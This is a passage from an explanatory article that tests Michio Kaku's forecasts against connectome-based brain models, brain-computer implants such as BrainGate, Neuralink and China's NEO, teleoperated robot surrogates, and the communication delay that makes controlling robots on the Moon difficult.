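Electron microscope images show that two neurons touch, but they usually don't show how strongly one affects the other, and often don't show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. They also don't show neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits behave. Because of these chemicals, a hungry animal and a full one respond differently with the same wiring. Researchers have now put a detailed model of some of the worm's circuits into a simulated body, where it reproduces a few basic behaviours, but they had to add a lot of information that was not in the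 wiring diagram.

Work on the fly has gone better than expected. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the brain emulation report, and his colleagues turned the map of the female fly's brain into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used simple point neurons and made the effect of each connection proportional to its number of synapses. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, they used software predictions of the chemical it releases. The only number they adjusted was the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same across the whole brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons strongly activated a neuron that extends its feeding tube.

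They then compared the model with experiments on living flies, mostly about feeding and antenna cleaning. Its predictions were correct in 91% of 164 tests. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can reveal function. But the tests involved short chains of neurons leading from a sense organ to a movement, where wiring probably matters most. The model's neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, while a real fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out learning and hunger. It is therefore well short of a brain emulation, which would have to reproduce the behaviour of a particular fly, including the habits that distinguish it from its genetically identical siblings.

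Researchers would need recordings of a real brain's activity to test an emulation, but recording lags far behind mapping. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. The record is about a million neurons in a mouse, just over 1% of its brain, and a few hundred at most in a person. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible.

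To get around this, they propose using small animals to learn rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, and then applying those rules to larger brains. This requires data on both the wiring and the neural activity of the same animal. Google's team and its partners have released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a young zebrafish, which has a transparent body and roughly 100,000 neurons.

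## Can people control machines and robot bodies by thought?

Recordings from a few hundred neurons are enough to let a paralysed person type, talk through a computer or steer a robot arm, though that is far too few neurons to explain a human brain. Kaku expected that by 2100 everyone would control computers, robots and even furniture by thought. Magnetic fields would move the furniture by acting on superconductors hidden inside it. He also predicted robot surrogates with sight and touch, which their operators would use for rescue work, for building a base on the Moon, or for doing a job in a foreign country without leaving home.

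As of late 2026, people can control machines with brain implants and can operate robots from a distance, but the two technologies have developed mostly separately. Probably no more than a few hundred people depend on brain implants to control machines, and nearly all of them are severely paralysed. People who operate robots from a distance almost always use headsets, gloves and joysticks.

### How a brain-computer interface works

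Suppose a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain wants to move a cursor to the left. She tries to move her hand, and neurons in her motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, fire even though no signal reaches the muscles. The electrodes record the voltage around them thousands of times a second. Software reduces these recordings to a few features, such as how often neurons fired near each electrode in the last fiftieth of a second. A decoder converts these features into a direction and speed, and the computer moves the cursor. She sees where it goes and corrects it, much as anyone does with an unfamiliar mouse. Researchers train the decoder beforehand by asking her to imagine following a cursor that moves by itself.

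An EEG cap works the same way without surgery, but the skull and scalp blur the signal. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons. Software can still detect a rhythm that weakens on one side of the head when a person imagines moving the opposite hand, which is enough to tell a few commands apart.

Better software has not removed this limit. In 2025, researchers at Meta tried to use brain activity alone to work out what healthy volunteers were typing. Their decoder got about two thirds of the characters wrong with EEG and about one third wrong with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields but requires a bulky scanner in a shielded room.

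### BrainGate, monkeys and ASIMO

Kaku's main example was BrainGate, an implant that the neuroscientist John Donoghue and his colleagues developed at Brown University. Two of its first four patients had spinal cord injuries, one had had a stroke, and one had ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons placed a square of 96 electrodes, four millimetres across, in the motor cortex. The first patient, Matthew Nagle, opened emails, changed television channels, and opened and closed an artificial hand. When the results appeared in 2006, one Californian newspaper ran the headline "Paralyzed Man Moves Mountains with Mind", according to VA Research Currents' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2007), although the cursor Nagle moved was rather unsteady.

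Kaku also described Miguel Nicolelis's experiments with monkeys at Duke University. In a 2003 experiment, monkeys moved a robot arm with a joystick while a computer learned how their brain activity matched the movements. After the researchers disconnected the joystick, the monkeys kept controlling the robot arm through their implants, eventually without moving their own arms. The early work came closest to a surrogate in 2008, when a monkey walking on a treadmill in North Carolina controlled the legs of a robot in Kyoto. When the treadmill stopped, she kept the robot walking for several minutes while she watched it on a screen.

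Kaku's third example was Honda's ASIMO robot, which a person wearing an EEG helmet could direct to make four motions. He credited the work to Kyoto University, but Honda says it worked with ATR, a research institute, and Shimadzu, an instrument maker. Scientific American noted that ATR is based in Kyoto, which probably explains Kaku's mistake. In his later article for The Scientist, he credited Honda.

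The demonstration was also limited. The wearer imagined moving the right hand, left hand or feet, or eating. The Japan Times reported that the helmet combined EEG with sensors that tracked blood flow. *New robot 'steered by human thought'* (2009) gives its accuracy as 90.6%. According to Discover's *Honda's Mind-Controlled Robot Could Be Your Avatar in the Real World*, Honda showed only a video because an audience might have distracted the wearer. A Honda scientist told Reuters that the company could not predict when it would have a product.

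Information theory offers a way to measure how much control the wearer had. A perfectly reliable choice between two options carries one bit, and a perfectly reliable choice among four carries two. Mistakes reduce this. If the system picks the right motion 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three, each choice carries

log₂ 4 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 ÷ 3) ≈ 2 − 0.14 − 0.49 = 1.37 bits.

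At Honda's 90.6% accuracy, each choice conveys 1.40 bits. Picking one letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, or between three and four such choices, and ASIMO took several seconds to respond to each one. The system was too limited for fetching a drink or doing a job.

### From moving a cursor to speaking

Researchers in the BrainGate trials have since made communication much faster, largely by changing what participants try to do.

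| Year | What the participant does | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Points a cursor at letters | about 8 | counts correct letters only |
| 2021 | Imagines writing by hand | about 18 | 6% of letters, before autocorrection |
| 2023 | Tries to speak | 62 | 24% of words |
| 2026 | Tries to speak, at home | 56 | under 1% of words in formal tests |

Each row gives one person's results, and the 2017 figure is for the fastest of three people. Researchers also tested everyday uses. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* (2018), three participants used an ordinary tablet for email and browsing, and two of them chatted with each other.

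To decode speech, surgeons put the electrodes in the area that controls the lips, tongue and jaw. As the person tries to talk, a neural network estimates many times a second which speech sound they are attempting. A language model then turns those sounds into a likely sentence. Accuracy depends heavily on vocabulary size. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026), the 2023 system got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words. A team in San Francisco, also in 2023, reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, and got a quarter of them wrong.

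For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) puts typing on a phone at 36 words a minute and ordinary conversation at 160.

The most impressive result so far is in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). A man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and held a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, which would take about 580 hours at his average speed, and also used the implant to control his computer's cursor. In formal tests, where he read words from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right. In everyday use he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, which is a better guide to life with the device. The result comes from only one man, who had the support of a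 research team.

### Robot arms and the sense of touch

Robot arms have improved more slowly. In 2012 Cathy Hutchinson, a BrainGate participant who had been unable to move her limbs since a stroke almost 15 years earlier, used a robot arm to lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it through a straw. She succeeded in four of six attempts. A language model can correct a garbled sentence because some words are much more likely than others, but guessing where somebody wants to put a bottle is harder.

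The lack of touch is another handicap. A person who can only see a robot hand has trouble judging whether it has a firm grip. In 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh reported a partial solution. Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed from the chest down, had electrodes in the part of his brain that processes touch as well as in his motor cortex. When sensors in the robot hand detected pressure, the electrodes stimulated his brain and he felt the pressure in his own hand. This cut his median time for picking up and moving an object from about 21 seconds to 10. Kaku's surrogates would need this feedback from a whole body, but so far researchers can produce it only for parts of a hand, and the speech implants don't provide it.

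### Implants in late 2026

Companies are now trying to turn such research into medical products. They differ mainly in where they put the electrodes. Electrodes inside the brain can record individual neurons, while those on its surface or in a blood vessel get a coarser signal but do less damage.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the cortex. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it permission to begin a pivotal trial of its implant, which is still experimental. A company normally needs this kind of large study before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants but has not announced the trial's size or length.

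Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein, so surgeons do not have to open the skull. Ten people received its implant in early trials. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised $200 million and was preparing a pivotal trial of its own. Paradromics, whose implant decodes speech, is at an earlier stage. It began human trials this year, and in October the FDA let it recruit participants nationwide.

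China was the first country to approve an implant for sale. On 13 March 2026 its regulator cleared NEO, a coin-sized device from the Shanghai company Neuracle, and four months later surgeons implanted it in the first patient to receive it by prescription. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) explains that the electrodes lie on the brain's protective outer membrane. When the patient thinks about moving a hand, the system directs a robotic glove to move the fingers. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, places its electrodes just under that membrane. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that NeuroXess's device entered a fast-track review in July.

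The evidence for NEO is encouraging but thin. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) says that all 32 trial patients improved their grasp, and that some kept part of the improvement after surgeons removed the device. Fudan's own hospital led the trial. One patient had trained for at least six hours a day, so the exercise may explain some of the improvement. But these patients had already stopped improving with ordinary rehabilitation. If the gains last without the implant, NEO is as much a treatment for damaged nerves as a way to control machines by thought.

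### Why healthy people have little reason to get one

For someone who cannot speak or move, the benefits of an implant can easily outweigh the risks. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study*, followed 14 BrainGate participants for a total of 12,203 days. They counted 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the connector, which in that system sticks out through the scalp. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the implant, and nobody had an infection inside the skull. That is a good record, but 14 people are too few to reveal a complication that affects one patient in a hundred.

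Implants can also lose their signal if scar tissue forms around the electrodes or the brain shifts. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient and the subject of Vance's *The Merge*, lost the use of about 85% of his electrode threads within weeks of his 2024 operation, when they slipped out of the brain tissue. Engineers rewrote the software to get more out of the remaining threads, and he later beat his earlier scores. Liu Qiyu (2026) writes in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that implant makers still have to prove that their devices are stable over the long term, improve quality of life and are affordable.

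Kaku knew that healthy people might not want any of this. He quotes Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who has written about human enhancement and who doubted that they would accept brain surgery when an external device could do much the same job. Later results support Stock. By Neuralink's own figures, Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second when clicking on targets, while its engineers manage about 10 with a mouse. The man with ALS communicates at about a third of the speed of normal speech. A healthy person would have no reason to get an implant unless it were far better than a hand or a voice, and neither of these is yet as good.

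Kaku could reply that his forecast runs to 2100 and that the technology need not involve surgery. But the most successful alternative uses signals from muscles instead of the brain. In 2025 Meta began selling a wristband that controls a pair of smart glasses by detecting electrical activity in the forearm muscles. In tests of the underlying technology, people wrote about 21 words a minute by moving a finger as if they held a pen. The wristband meets most of the demand for hands-free control, and users can take it off, unlike an implant.

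### Surrogates that people operate by hand

The best test of surrogates so far was the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition that ended in California in November 2022. Seventeen teams brought robots to the final. Judges operated the robots. They had less than an hour to learn each system, then 25 minutes to complete ten tasks from another room. They drove the robot to a desk, talked to a person there, flipped a switch, picked out a heavy canister by its weight, and used a power drill to remove a bolt. In the last task, they had to find a rough stone among smooth ones by touch, because a screen hid the stones.

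Four teams completed all ten tasks. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, did so in 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Its operator wore a virtual reality headset and gloves that resisted the fingers when the robot gripped something. This is very close to what Kaku described, except without an EEG helmet. But the organisers had designed the course for robots, and a person in the room could probably have finished it in a couple of minutes.

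His idea of foreign workers has also come true on a small scale. The Tokyo company Telexistence has installed robots that restock drinks in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. In 2025 about 60 people in Manila monitored them, each responsible for around 50 machines. The robots mostly work by themselves, but in about 4% of cases one drops a can or gets stuck, and a worker puts on a headset and takes over with joysticks. These workers earned roughly $250 to $315 a month, so employers have an obvious reason to hire them. At a café in Tokyo, people whose disabilities keep them at home wait on tables through small robots. Some control the robots with their eyes, which requires no surgery either.

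Makers of humanoid robots also use remote operators, though often as a temporary measure. Staff helped Tesla's Optimus robots serve drinks and chat with guests at an event in October 2024, and 1X planned similar help for its home robot. Engineers can use recordings of these sessions to train the robots to do the tasks alone. Kaku imagined surrogates as a lasting way for people to work at a distance, but if this training succeeds, many of the operator jobs will be short-lived.

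Rescue work is a stronger case, because conditions are unpredictable and a mistake can be fatal. Kaku's book came out four days after the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. The following month, workers used hand controllers to steer tracked robots with cameras and radiation sensors into the plant. Remotely operated machines have worked there ever since, and in 2024 one retrieved the first small sample of melted fuel.

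### The delay to the Moon

Kaku told Big Think that surrogates would be by far the cheapest way to run a permanent Moon base. Robots do not need food or air, and they do not have to come home. An astronaut could sit in a living room on Earth and control one mentally. In the interview he also suggested surrogates for Mars, although in his book he had ruled out controlling them from Earth because radio signals take too long to reach them. He did not mention that signal delay also affects the Moon.

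The Moon is on average 384,400 kilometres away, so a signal travelling at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres a second, takes about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. If a surrogate on the Moon let a spanner slip from a height of one metre, it would take 1.1 seconds to fall in the Moon's weak gravity. The picture would take 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, so the spanner would land before the operator saw it slip. Touch is even harder, because the operator would feel resistance well after the robot's hand had started pushing too hard. A brain implant would not shorten the delay, which comes from the distance. Between Manila and Tokyo, light in a cable makes the round trip in only about 0.03 seconds.

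People can work with a delay of a few seconds if they go slowly. In 1973 Soviet drivers in Crimea steered the rover Lunokhod 2 across 39 kilometres of the Moon using still pictures that arrived several seconds apart. To lift, fit and fasten the parts of a base, a robot would have to balance and adjust its grip without waiting for instructions from Earth. Its operator could then use just a keyboard to tell it which panel to fit next.
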